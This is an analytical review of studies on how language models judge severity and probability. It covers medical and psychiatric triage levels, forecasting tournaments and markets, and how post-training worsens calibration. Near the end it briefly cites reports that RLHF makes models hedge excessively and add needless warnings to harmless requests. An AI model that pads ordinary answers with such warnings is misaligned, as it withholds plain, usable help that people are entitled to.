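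The asthma case with objective data is the strongest evidence of a real fault in ChatGPT Health. The message included the measurements that justified the label, yet the tool advised waiting in 13 of 16 responses. The answer format cannot be the whole explanation, because the other six models received the reference version of that prompt and chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. The study log lists the model behind the tool as a version of GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models at the time. Mount Sinai says the team will test updated versions of the tool, which could show whether the fault persists.

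## Where other triage and severity studies find the errors

ChatGPT Health was least accurate at the two ends of its scale. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Veith Weilnhammer and colleagues used a very similar four-level scale to test models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 written psychiatric cases. These chatbots showed the opposite pattern, doing best on emergencies and worst on a level near the middle.

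### Psychiatric cases

The researchers chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric condition and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect, and used GPT-5.4 to write one case at each level of urgency. Level A meant self-care or an appointment already booked, B an assessment within a week, C an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and D immediate emergency care. A psychiatrist screened every case. Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote each case as a message from the patient or someone close to them, and the chatbots had to assign each message a level.

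They under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by one level. They were right about 46.2% of level A cases and 52.4% of level C cases, but only 19.6% of level B cases, which is worse than guessing. In 763 of their 786 errors, they rated the case too urgent. Every error on levels B and C was upward, whereas compression would have pushed level B cases up and level C cases down.

The 23 misses came from only nine of the 28 emergencies. Seven chatbots missed the same patient, who had severe panic disorder, had eaten too little for five days and could not stay safe alone. In most of the misses, the chatbots described the deterioration correctly but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as reassuring. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake when it treated an asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

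Some of the over-triage may come from the labels. Fifty clinicians rated the same cases and also tended to rate them as more urgent than the labels did. Of the 11 level B cases they clearly agreed on, they put five in level C. Two clinicians agreed on 63% of cases on average, and a clinician and a chatbot on 58%. Still, when Weilnhammer and colleagues scored the chatbots against the clinicians' clear verdicts, the chatbots overrated urgency 214 times and underrated it 37 times.

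### Ranking cases and placing thresholds

A chatbot can rank patients correctly by severity and still assign them the wrong triage levels, because it sets the cutoffs between levels in the wrong places. Similarly, two doctors might agree on who is sicker, but the one with the lower threshold for an emergency would send more people to hospital.

The psychiatric study points mainly to misplaced thresholds. It compared each chatbot's ordering of the cases with that of the labels, using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. The chatbots scored between 0.79 and 0.87, although their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. A statistical model fitted the answers much better when each chatbot had its own thresholds, but letting the chatbots also differ in how sharply they separated the levels barely improved the fit.

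The researchers then tried to repair the thresholds by finding, for each chatbot, the relabelling of its four answers that gave the highest accuracy without reversing their order. For example, if a chatbot tended to rate cases too high, the rule might change its C to a B. They fitted these rules on one set of messages and applied them to new messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none of the 13 chatbots still available recognised fewer emergencies. Many errors remained because relabelling cannot separate two cases that a chatbot put in the same level. Since the new messages described the same cases, the result doesn't show that the rules would work on new patients.

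A model's thresholds can cause compression on an urgency scale. If it sets the bar too high both for calling a case an emergency and for advising a patient to stay at home, grave and trivial cases end up in the levels between. Llama 4 Maverick came close to this pattern. It rated 26 of 28 level C cases correctly, but put 6 of 28 emergencies in level C and rated 22 of 28 level A cases too high. GPT-5.4's ratings shifted upward instead. It recognised all 28 emergencies, but also called 21 of the 28 level C cases emergencies.

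Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran their cases without the scale, which matters because the answer format had such a large effect on the medical cases in the replication of the ChatGPT Health test. In this control, the chatbots saw no definitions of the levels and wrote one sentence of advice, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 then assigned to a level. The pattern hardly changed, with the chatbots recognising 96.2% of emergencies and 29.8% of level B cases, over-triaging 39.6% of all cases and under-triaging 1.4%. The grading weakens this result, because Claude had to classify each answer by the most urgent action it recommended. Advice to see a doctor next week, but to go to hospital if things got worse, could therefore count as emergency advice. The graders in the replication ignored such conditional advice.

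*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) tests a telephone triage system that takes the choice of threshold away from the model. GPT-5.2 answers yes-or-no questions from a guideline for nurses, arranged from the most urgent level to the least, and a fixed rule picks the level attached to the first "yes". On 566 written scenarios, the system was right 95% of the time, compared with 47% when GPT-5.2 chose the level itself, and over-triage fell from 44% to 2%. The test favours the system, because the guideline's publisher wrote each scenario to test one of the guideline's questions. But the results suggest that GPT-5.2 could read the relevant facts from the notes and made most of its errors when turning them into a level.

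The same paper is one of the few to directly report a shift toward the middle. Janiszewski and colleagues reran two earlier triage methods on GPT-5.2 and found that the errors leaned "toward over-triage and the middle of the scale". Grouping the outcomes into four levels hid this pattern. A coarse scale can hide compression because a rating may move to the next fine level but stay within the same broad one.

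### Records from emergency departments

Models' ratings are harder to score for real patients than for written cases, because the reference label is usually whatever the staff decided at the time. The largest of these studies, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. It compared the models' ratings on the five-level Emergency Severity Index (ESI) with those of the 25 emergency physicians who had triaged the patients. On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, by between 0.15 levels (GPT-5 Instant) and 0.74 levels (Grok 4). Exact agreement ranged from 34% to 59%.

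Compression can produce an average shift of this kind as easily as general caution can. Suppose 60% of patients belong in level 4, 30% in level 3 and 10% in level 2, and a model puts everybody in level 3. It overrates 60% of patients and underrates 10%, each by one level, so its ratings are half a level too urgent on average. That is well within the range of the seven models, although this model has no general bias toward urgency. Telling the two explanations apart would require a breakdown by level.

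A model that leans toward urgency on one question may not do so on another. GPT-5 Instant rated patients as slightly too urgent on the ESI, but it identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians admitted to hospital. It agreed poorly with the physicians on both questions, so its main problem was probably that it could not tell the cases apart.

The best evidence that models avoid the top of the scale comes from other studies that used MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency visits to a Boston hospital. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models for gender bias and also found that all five used level 1 less often than the hospital's staff had. Gemini 3 Flash assigned level 1 to 1.6% of cases, compared with 16.8% in the staff's labels, and put 78% of the cases staff had labeled level 1 in level 2. Random error would be unlikely to move so many patients down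 a level.

The models may have lacked evidence that the nurses had, such as the sight of a patient turning blue, because they were given only the complaint, the vital signs, the medications and a few other facts. The labels are uncertain too. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, found that GPT-4o also underused level 1 on records from this hospital, and they warned that the labels were nurses' first judgments and "quite prone to mistakes".

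Another possible explanation is that the threshold is too high, and an older experiment gives this some support. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 pairs of real patients from San Francisco and asked which was more urgent. It was right for 89% of 10,000 pairs, about as often as a resident physician on a smaller sample. When one patient belonged in level 1 and the other in level 2, it was right 86% of the time, which is comparable to an AUROC of 0.86. If GPT-4 could usually tell these two groups apart, a newer model that puts most of both in level 2 may be using too high a threshold for level 1. The comparison isn't exact because GPT-4 read histories that physicians had written after triage, which may have contained more information.

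Lee and colleagues also raised accuracy on the Boston records from 57% to 68% by adding 40 similar past patients, with their levels, to the prompt. The examples may have shown the model how this hospital separates one level from the next, but they could equally have supplied medical knowledge that the model lacked.

*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested older Claude models on 2,000 cases from the same database. None was accurate on the most severe cases, though none confused the most critical patients with the least serious. The paper describes the errors as usually one level too urgent, but its figures hardly support that. With vital signs included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 64.4% of cases, one level too urgent in 18.0%, and either not urgent enough or at least two levels too urgent in the remaining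 17.6%. Claude 3 Haiku was one level too urgent in only 7.2% of cases and made one of the other errors in 33.9%. The sample had few level 4 patients and none in level 5, so the results show little about how the models treat mild cases.

### Children, nurses and two chatbots

Nurses show the clearest pull toward the middle in any of these studies. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) covers 1,505 children at an emergency department in Istanbul. Nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 each gave every child an ESI level, and the researchers treated a paediatric specialist's level as correct. The specialists put no child in level 1, so the most severe correct level was 2.

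The nurses rated 81 of the 129 level 2 children too low and 279 of the 572 level 5 children too high. They put 878 children in level 4, while the specialists put 353 there. A full breakdown of the nurses' ratings makes it possible to group the children by either the specialist's level or the nurse's.

| ESI level | Average nurse rating of children whom specialists put at this level | Average specialist rating of children whom nurses put at this level |
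|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The nurses' ratings look strongly compressed when the children are grouped by the specialist's level, but almost perfectly calibrated when they are grouped by the nurses' own ratings, because the children the nurses put in each level belonged there on average. The nurses behaved much like the judge who halves a noisy reading. The calculation treats the levels as equally spaced and a single specialist's opinion as the truth, but it suggests that the nurses' main difficulty was telling the children apart rather than a reluctance to use extreme levels. When they put a child in level 2, they were right 48 times out of 49, but they rated 81 critically ill children too low.

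ChatGPT 4o agreed with the specialists on 76.1% of children, compared with 53.1% for the nurses, and recognised 107 of the 129 critical cases. It under-triaged 223 children and over-triaged 137, and its most common error was to put a level 3 child in the less urgent level 4. Grok 3 recognised 126 of the critical cases but over-triaged 547 children, more than either the nurses or ChatGPT.

The paper's counts are not fully reliable. According to its summary, nurses under-triaged 519 children and over-triaged 187, but its breakdown adds up to 411 and 295. Nurses under-triaged more children than either chatbot did, whichever figure is used. The paper also describes Grok moving 426 children up from level 5 to level 4 and 172 from level 3 to level 2, which adds up to 598, more than the paper's total of 547. The direction of Grok's errors is therefore more reliable than their number.

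### Newer models and the mix of cases

Two studies from late 2026 looked at more recent models, and neither found the strong lean toward urgency seen in the psychiatric cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases, three times each. The systems gave free-text answers in Chinese, and two urologists sorted the answers into emergency care, an outpatient visit or observation at home. Accuracy was 89.1%.

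Half of the cases were emergencies, so, as Cai and colleagues point out, a program that sent everybody to the emergency department would be right 50% of the time and would never miss an emergency, although it would be useless for triage. A test with more emergencies also leaves less room for over-triage and more for under-triage, so the error totals from two tests with different mixes of cases are not comparable.

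The systems missed the emergency in only 6 of 450 answers to emergency cases, and five of those answers came from Claude. In nearly all the other errors, the systems confused cases that needed an outpatient visit with cases that could be managed at home. About a quarter of the answers to home cases were too urgent. Another 15% of the answers to outpatient cases were not urgent enough, which general caution would not explain.

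A reassuring detail again contributed to one of Claude's misses. The patient was a 58-year-old with diabetes, a mild fever, and numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus, which can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue. Claude partly blamed the numbness on diabetic nerve damage and recommended a clinic visit "today or tomorrow", with emergency care only if the fever, swelling or pain got worse.

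*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested models on 150 respiratory questions and found that errors on serious cases were more common. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11. Over all 150 questions, Grok 4.1 under-triaged 20 and over-triaged 11, while ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 7 and over-triaged 8. Grok 4.1 tended to underestimate urgency here, although Grok 3 had tended to overestimate it with the children in Istanbul, so it is risky to assume that a company's models always err in the same direction.

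### Severity outside medicine

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models which of two households needed housing more, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent, and combined the choices into a ranking. They then measured how often the choices were circular (A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A) and how much the ranking changed when they repeated the process. Llama's choices were the most consistent within a run, and Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

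Pairwise comparisons don't use thresholds, which makes them attractive for allocating a fixed number of places. For the same reason, they cannot reveal compression, since a model that rated every household between 4 and 6 out of 10 could produce the same ranking as one that used the whole scale. Pokharel and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. The evidence here on errors at the two ends of a severity scale therefore still comes only from medical studies, and it may not apply to software flaws or essays, where the scales and the consequences of a mistake are different.

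### The studies compared

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have since released newer models to succeed all of theirs in these studies. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and the Claude 3 and 3.5 models are the most dated. In the table, "unclear" means the available figures do not show the direction of error at that end of the scale.

| Study | System | Scale | Severe end | Mild end | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
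| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 4 levels | 5.5% too low | 54% too high | Upward shift |
| Janiszewski and colleagues | GPT-5.2 alone | 14 outcomes | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly too urgent |
| Nedos and colleagues | 7 models | ESI | Unclear | Unclear | Too urgent on average; shift or compression |
| Young and Matthews | Gemini 3 Flash | ESI | 78% of level 1 put in level 2 | Unclear | Avoids the top level |
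| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o | ESI | Too few level 1 ratings | Unclear | Avoids the top level |
| Gaber and colleagues | Claude 3 and 3.5 | ESI | Often too low | No level 5 cases | Errors in both directions |
| Aygun and colleagues | Nurses | ESI, levels 2–5 | 63% too low | 49% too high | Looks compressed, but nearly calibrated |
| Aygun and colleagues | ChatGPT 4o | ESI, levels 2–5 | 17% too low | Unclear | Slight downward lean |
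| Aygun and colleagues | Grok 3 | ESI, levels 2–5 | 2% too low | Often too high | Mostly too urgent |
| Cai and colleagues | 6 systems | 3 levels | 1% too low | About 25% too high | Confuses outpatient and home care |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* | 3 chatbots | Urgency levels | 8–22% too low | Unclear | Varies by model |

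## How language models' forecasts compare with outcomes and markets

Forecasting tests score a model against what happened, which is a firmer standard than the expert opinions used in triage studies, because experts are sometimes wrong. The models also state a probability instead of choosing a triage level, so an analyst can check directly whether their estimates are too close to 50%. These tests have found models too cautious in some settings and too confident in others.

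### How forecasting tests work

A typical question from a recent tournament asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. The model answers with a probability. Once the outcome is clear, the testers calculate the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

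A forecasting test works only if the model doesn't already know the answers. Testers can use past events that happened after the model's training data ends, or they can ask about the future and wait. Using past events is quicker, but most forecasting systems can search the web and may find the answer there. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *AIA Forecaster*, a paper on a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They set a search tool to return nothing later than July 2024, but it returned a share price from July 2025 because the web page had updated automatically. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. One open-weight OpenAI model got the best score of any they tried, but the score was meaningless because leaks affected 57% of the questions.

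A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are, so researchers need a benchmark to judge it against. They usually use prediction market prices and the forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

### How accurate the best systems are

ForecastBench is an ongoing test with 500 questions per round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before.

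The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result.

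A tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by giving people and bots the same questions at about the same time. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which means they typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25 over 99 questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26 for the summer, a difference of about a quarter of one percent that could easily be due to chance. The best individuals are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every single bot.

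AI agents also do well in open competition. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus summer cup in August. The leading systems are specialised and combine several models with search tools. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

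The best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best people, but that is weak evidence about whether their estimates are compressed. If an event has a 97% chance and a forecaster answers 90%, the expected Brier score rises by only 0.0049, the square of 0.07. A system could make that mistake often and still match the superforecasters, especially if the superforecasters make it too.

### Signs of hedging in the AIA Forecaster

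Alur and colleagues concluded that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious". In their system, several agents search the news and forecast independently, a supervisor model resolves their disagreements, and a final step moves the forecast away from 50%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters and 0.1221 for OpenAI's o3, the model it was built on. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, it scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106.

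In one example of hedging, o3 used information up to 21 July 2024 to estimate the chance that César Cielo would still hold the world record in the 50-metre freestyle on 20 August. It reasoned that the record had stood for 14 years, which suggested a chance above 99% that it would survive any given week. It then listed some small risks and lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns".

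This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 99% was for a random week. The question covered a month that included the Paris Olympics, where the fastest swimmers in the world would race this distance. The record had survived three earlier Olympics, but that is too few to show that the chance of it being broken at a fourth was below 3%. Subtracting a percentage point for unspecified risks does look like hedging, but 97% may have been a good estimate, or even too high.

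The other example has a similar weakness. In it, o3 forecast whether an index of American corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index had risen in about 61% of past months, and o3 lowered its estimate from 62% to 60%. The index did rise, but a single rise doesn't show that 60% was too low.

The ForecastBench scores provide better evidence. Alur and colleagues calculated what multiplier on the logits of their system's forecasts would give the best Brier score. This multiplier, which is close to the calibration slope, was 2.27. That indicates compression, and it would turn a forecast of 70% into 87%. The multiplier for the superforecasters' median forecast was 1.72, which indicates less compression. Both sets of forecasts combine several opinions, which can itself produce compression, as the next section explains.

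This evidence mostly concerns moderate forecasts. When the researchers applied a multiplier of about 1.73, the largest improvements came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. The Brier score barely responds to changes in forecasts near 0% or 100%. Raising a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the score by only about 0.00002, so the best multiplier for the whole set could be quite wrong for very small risks.

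### Prophet Arena and market prices

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found that models' probabilities were less extreme than market prices. Their test, Prophet Arena, takes live questions from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news reports and current prices. The main results cover 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports. For a sample of 100 events, they plotted each model's probability against the market's, using only contracts that resolved "yes".

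Most of the models' probabilities were lower than the market's. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability close to 100%, even when the market did. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market price more closely, and Claude Sonnet 4's estimates were sometimes slightly above it when the price was between 50 and 60 cents.

Leaving out the contracts that resolved "no" can make a calibrated forecaster look too cautious. Suppose half of all contracts have a 90% chance of paying out, half have a 10% chance, and the market price always matches the true chance. A forecaster with less information identifies a contract's group correctly 80% of the time. When a contract seems likely to pay out to this forecaster, its real chance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. When it seems unlikely to, the chance is 26%. A forecaster who gives these two estimates is perfectly calibrated.

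| Contracts | Average market price | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out | 82% | 62% |
| Did not pay out | 18% | 38% |

On the contracts that paid out, the forecaster's probabilities are 20 points below the market's. Its forecasts are closer to 50% because it has less information, and moving them further from 50% would make them less accurate. Traders on Kalshi probably had better information at times. Yang and colleagues found that some models beat the market when the event was far off, but that prices reflected news faster and became more accurate than the models as the event approached.

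However, the models had access to the price. A forecaster who knows the price and uses it well is at least as well informed as the market. If prices are calibrated, that forecaster's average forecast for contracts that paid out should be no lower than the average price. So either the models gave the price too little weight, or the prices were not calibrated.

The error may well have been in the market prices. Over the full set of events, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 6.9 percentage points for market prices and 4.2 for GPT-5. Even Llama 4 Scout, which tended not to give probabilities near 100%, had a smaller gap than the market, at 6.0 points. If the prices were too extreme, as Le found for weather contracts shortly before closing, the models' less extreme estimates were justified. But these averages don't show the direction of the errors, so they can't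 establish whether the prices were too extreme.

### Overconfidence on Kalshi questions

Prophet Arena's questions came from Kalshi. Nel also used Kalshi questions, 300 of them, and found that Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts were too extreme at both ends of the scale. The other four models in that study were overconfident as well. The table shows how often each model's yes-or-no answer was wrong when its confidence was above 90%. A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time.

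| Model | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.4% |

The error rates in the table are more trustworthy than the paper's most dramatic claim, that DeepSeek was right only 31% of the time at this level of confidence. The 31% is the share of those questions that resolved "yes", but DeepSeek, like GPT-5.2, seems to have often reported confidence in its own answer even when that answer was "no". The error rates avoid this problem because they measure how often the answer itself was wrong. They still show substantial overconfidence, although the groups are small.

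Differences in the information given to the models may explain the contrast with Prophet Arena. Nel gave the models only the question and the rules for resolving it, with no news or prices, and the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended. A cautious forecaster with so little information would seldom give a probability above 90%.

A live test by Alur and colleagues suggests that access to news matters a great deal. On 64 prediction market questions that closed in August 2025, their system had a Brier score of 0.1002 with web search and 0.3609 without it. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 however little the forecaster knows. So without search the system was very probably overconfident, even though its forecasts on ForecastBench had been too cautious before correction. Some of the overconfidence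 may come from the system's final step, which moves every forecast away from 50% whether or not the evidence is good.

### Differences between kinds of question

Calibration may also vary by subject. Nel reports a Brier score of 0.172 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 election questions, but 0.357 on 19 questions in Kalshi's "mentions" category, where traders bet on whether somebody will say a particular word. The second score is worse than the model would have got by answering 50% every time, which suggests overconfidence, though 19 questions are too few to be sure. A correction that improves forecasts on one subject could therefore make them worse on another.

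ForecastBench combines market questions with data-series questions, and the two sets are very different. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a system that keeps a running summary of its evidence and a current probability as it searches. Its scores on 400 questions correspond to a Brier score of about 0.03 on market questions and 0.14 on data-series questions. Market questions are easier partly because the system sees the market price, which is often close to 0% or 100%. Data-series questions include whether a share price will be higher in a month than it is now, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

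A forecaster whose estimates are rightly near 50% on data-series questions and near 0% or 100% on market questions shows no compression on either. But a single average over both sets could hide compression on one and overconfidence on the other. Murphy tried adjusting forecasts separately for each source of questions, but this did not clearly improve the overall accuracy of the version built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

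Metaculus also found differences between question types. In spring 2026, the bot team scored −2.51 against the professionals on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. These scores measure accuracy, not calibration, and come from small samples, including only nine multiple-choice questions.

### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

Both Kalshi studies report calibration in bands ten percentage points wide, which group a forecast of 9% with one of 0.5%. In Nel's study, the 36 forecasts below 10% that Claude Opus 4.5 made were far too low on average, but readers can't tell from that average whether the ones below 5% were any better than the rest. In Prophet Arena, o3 was the best calibrated of 23 models and was almost always right when its forecast was below 10% or above 90%. This rules out gross overconfidence but is compatible with some compression, since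 events given a 92% chance should fail to happen about one time in twelve.

Some systems cannot express very small risks. Murphy's system submits forecasts through a tool that raises any probability below 2% to 2% and lowers any above 98% to 98%. If a run ends without a submission, the limits are 5% and 95%. These limits protect the system's score from the occasional disastrous error, but they also guarantee that each run overstates a risk of 1 in 1,000 at least twentyfold, whatever the underlying model estimated.

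*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, found that half of the benchmark's market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. The analysis covers more than 3,000 resolved market questions, so about 1,500 should fall in this range. The average entrant did worst relative to the market price on these questions and best on those where the market was least certain. Excessive caution would produce this pattern, but so would random error, as it does at the ends of a triage scale.

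These questions are also a poor test of a model's unaided judgment, because most entrants see a market price. Dominus compared runs of ForecastBench's own baseline models with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. So when a model and the market both give an event a 1% chance, the model may just be copying the market.

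Tournaments have few questions about events with a real chance far below 1%. Organisers prefer questions that interest people and resolve within weeks or months. Prophet Arena, for instance, selects events partly by trading volume and price movements, and Alur and colleagues left out markets with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. Questions whose answers seem obvious attract little trading, so these rules tend to exclude them. Some questions about disasters are still included, such as one on ForecastBench about whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025. But a few such questions, all resolving "no", cannot show whether a forecast should have been 2%, 0.1% or less.

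The number of questions needed to show that a forecast is too high grows quickly as the probability falls. Suppose a system gives 2% to each of a series of unrelated events that are really much rarer. Even if none of the first 100 happen, that wouldn't rule out 2%, because there would be a 13% chance of seeing none if 2% were right. It takes about 150 events to bring that chance below 5%, and about 3,000 for forecasts of 0.1%. The matched comparison between bots and professionals in spring 2026 had 63 yes-or-no questions in total.

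Rare catastrophes are harder still to forecast, because they often have no active market to copy and no long record to provide a base rate. The events may also be connected, so one war or pandemic could make many forecasts wrong at once. Success on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's 1% estimate for a catastrophe is right, and the tournament results don't establish whether such an estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

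## How a stated probability can end up too close to the middle

To make a forecast, a language model reads the evidence, combines it with what it learned in training, and produces a number or a phrase such as "unlikely". A program may then average several answers. Any of these steps could compress the estimate toward the middle or make it overconfident, though researchers have measured overconfidence more often.

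### Weak evidence

Sometimes a moderate estimate only reflects weak evidence. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The questions called for a short answer, such as a name, and came with news articles. The model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26–33% of the time when they didn't. A confidence of around 30% is therefore about right when the articles don't mention the correct answer.

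### Rare extremes in the training data

A referee of the ChatGPT Health study suggested that models judge extreme cases worse because they saw few of them in training. This could cause compression. If nearly all the chest pain in a model's training text was harmless, the model might give a high probability of a heart attack only when the evidence was unusually strong. Its estimates would be reasonable for patients like those in the text, but too low for a group with more heart attacks.

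Training text may not lack extreme cases, though. Medical case reports, exam questions and news stories probably make emergencies and disasters seem far more common than they are. A model trained on them might overstate rare dangers because the text contains too many examples of them.

To test directly whether rarity causes compression, researchers could train several copies of one pretrained model on the same number of cases each, vary the share of extreme cases (for example 1%, 5% and 25%), and give all the copies the same test. If rarity does cause compression, the calibration slope should rise as the share of extreme cases falls. The prompt would have to state how common extreme cases are in the test. Otherwise, a copy's estimates might look compressed only because they reflected the proportions in its training data. It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment.

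### Training after pretraining

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and give helpful answers, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the pretrained GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" and includes graphs showing that its calibration on multiple-choice questions was much worse after post-training.

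Newer models show the same change. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, rose from an average of 6 percentage points to 22, even though accuracy improved. Post-training itself accounted for 13 points of the increase, and the chat format for the rest. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, but the post-trained models were overconfident. They were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 18 points when they had to state a percentage.

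In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of models about 22,000 factual questions and measured confidence by the average probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Their counts show how often answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong, which should be no more than 5% of the time.

| Model | Wrong before post-training | Wrong after post-training |
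|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The confidence measure averages over every word, so predictable filler in a chatty answer can raise it. The paper also gives two different counts of confident errors for the post-trained Qwen3-8B, 1,768 and 924. But the effect goes in the same direction for all five pairs. In a further test on three pairs, the post-trained models still made at least four times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones when both received the same plain prompts.

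In the same study, the post-trained models' confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, those with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia views a month. The pretrained models gave low probabilities to their answers about unfamiliar subjects. This evidence is indirect, since obscure facts are not the same as extreme risks, but rarity in the training data was associated here with overconfidence after post-training.

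The way training scores answers probably explains much of the change. Pretraining uses the log score, a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best average score by giving its true probabilities. Some post-training methods only reward the preferred answer, which doesn't encourage calibration in the same way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with further training on example answers, and one with additional training on pairs of better and worse answers. Only the training on pairs doesn't use a proper scoring rule, and the version that had it was significantly miscalibrated. The other two were better calibrated.

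This damage may be reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), training on example answers restored good calibration in a small Qwen model whose earlier training had ended with reinforcement learning. But benchmarks give developers little reason to do this. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by always guessing.

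Alur and colleagues write that models hedge toward 50%, "likely" because of RLHF, but they did not test this explanation. In a comment on the LessWrong post *are language models good at making predictions*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern had earlier noted that GPT-4's forecasts bunched around 60%, as if somebody had tuned the model to be noncommittal. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-4 report that RLHF can lead to excessive hedging on harmless requests, but a model that adds needless warnings to its prose won't necessarily lower a forecast from 98% to 90%.

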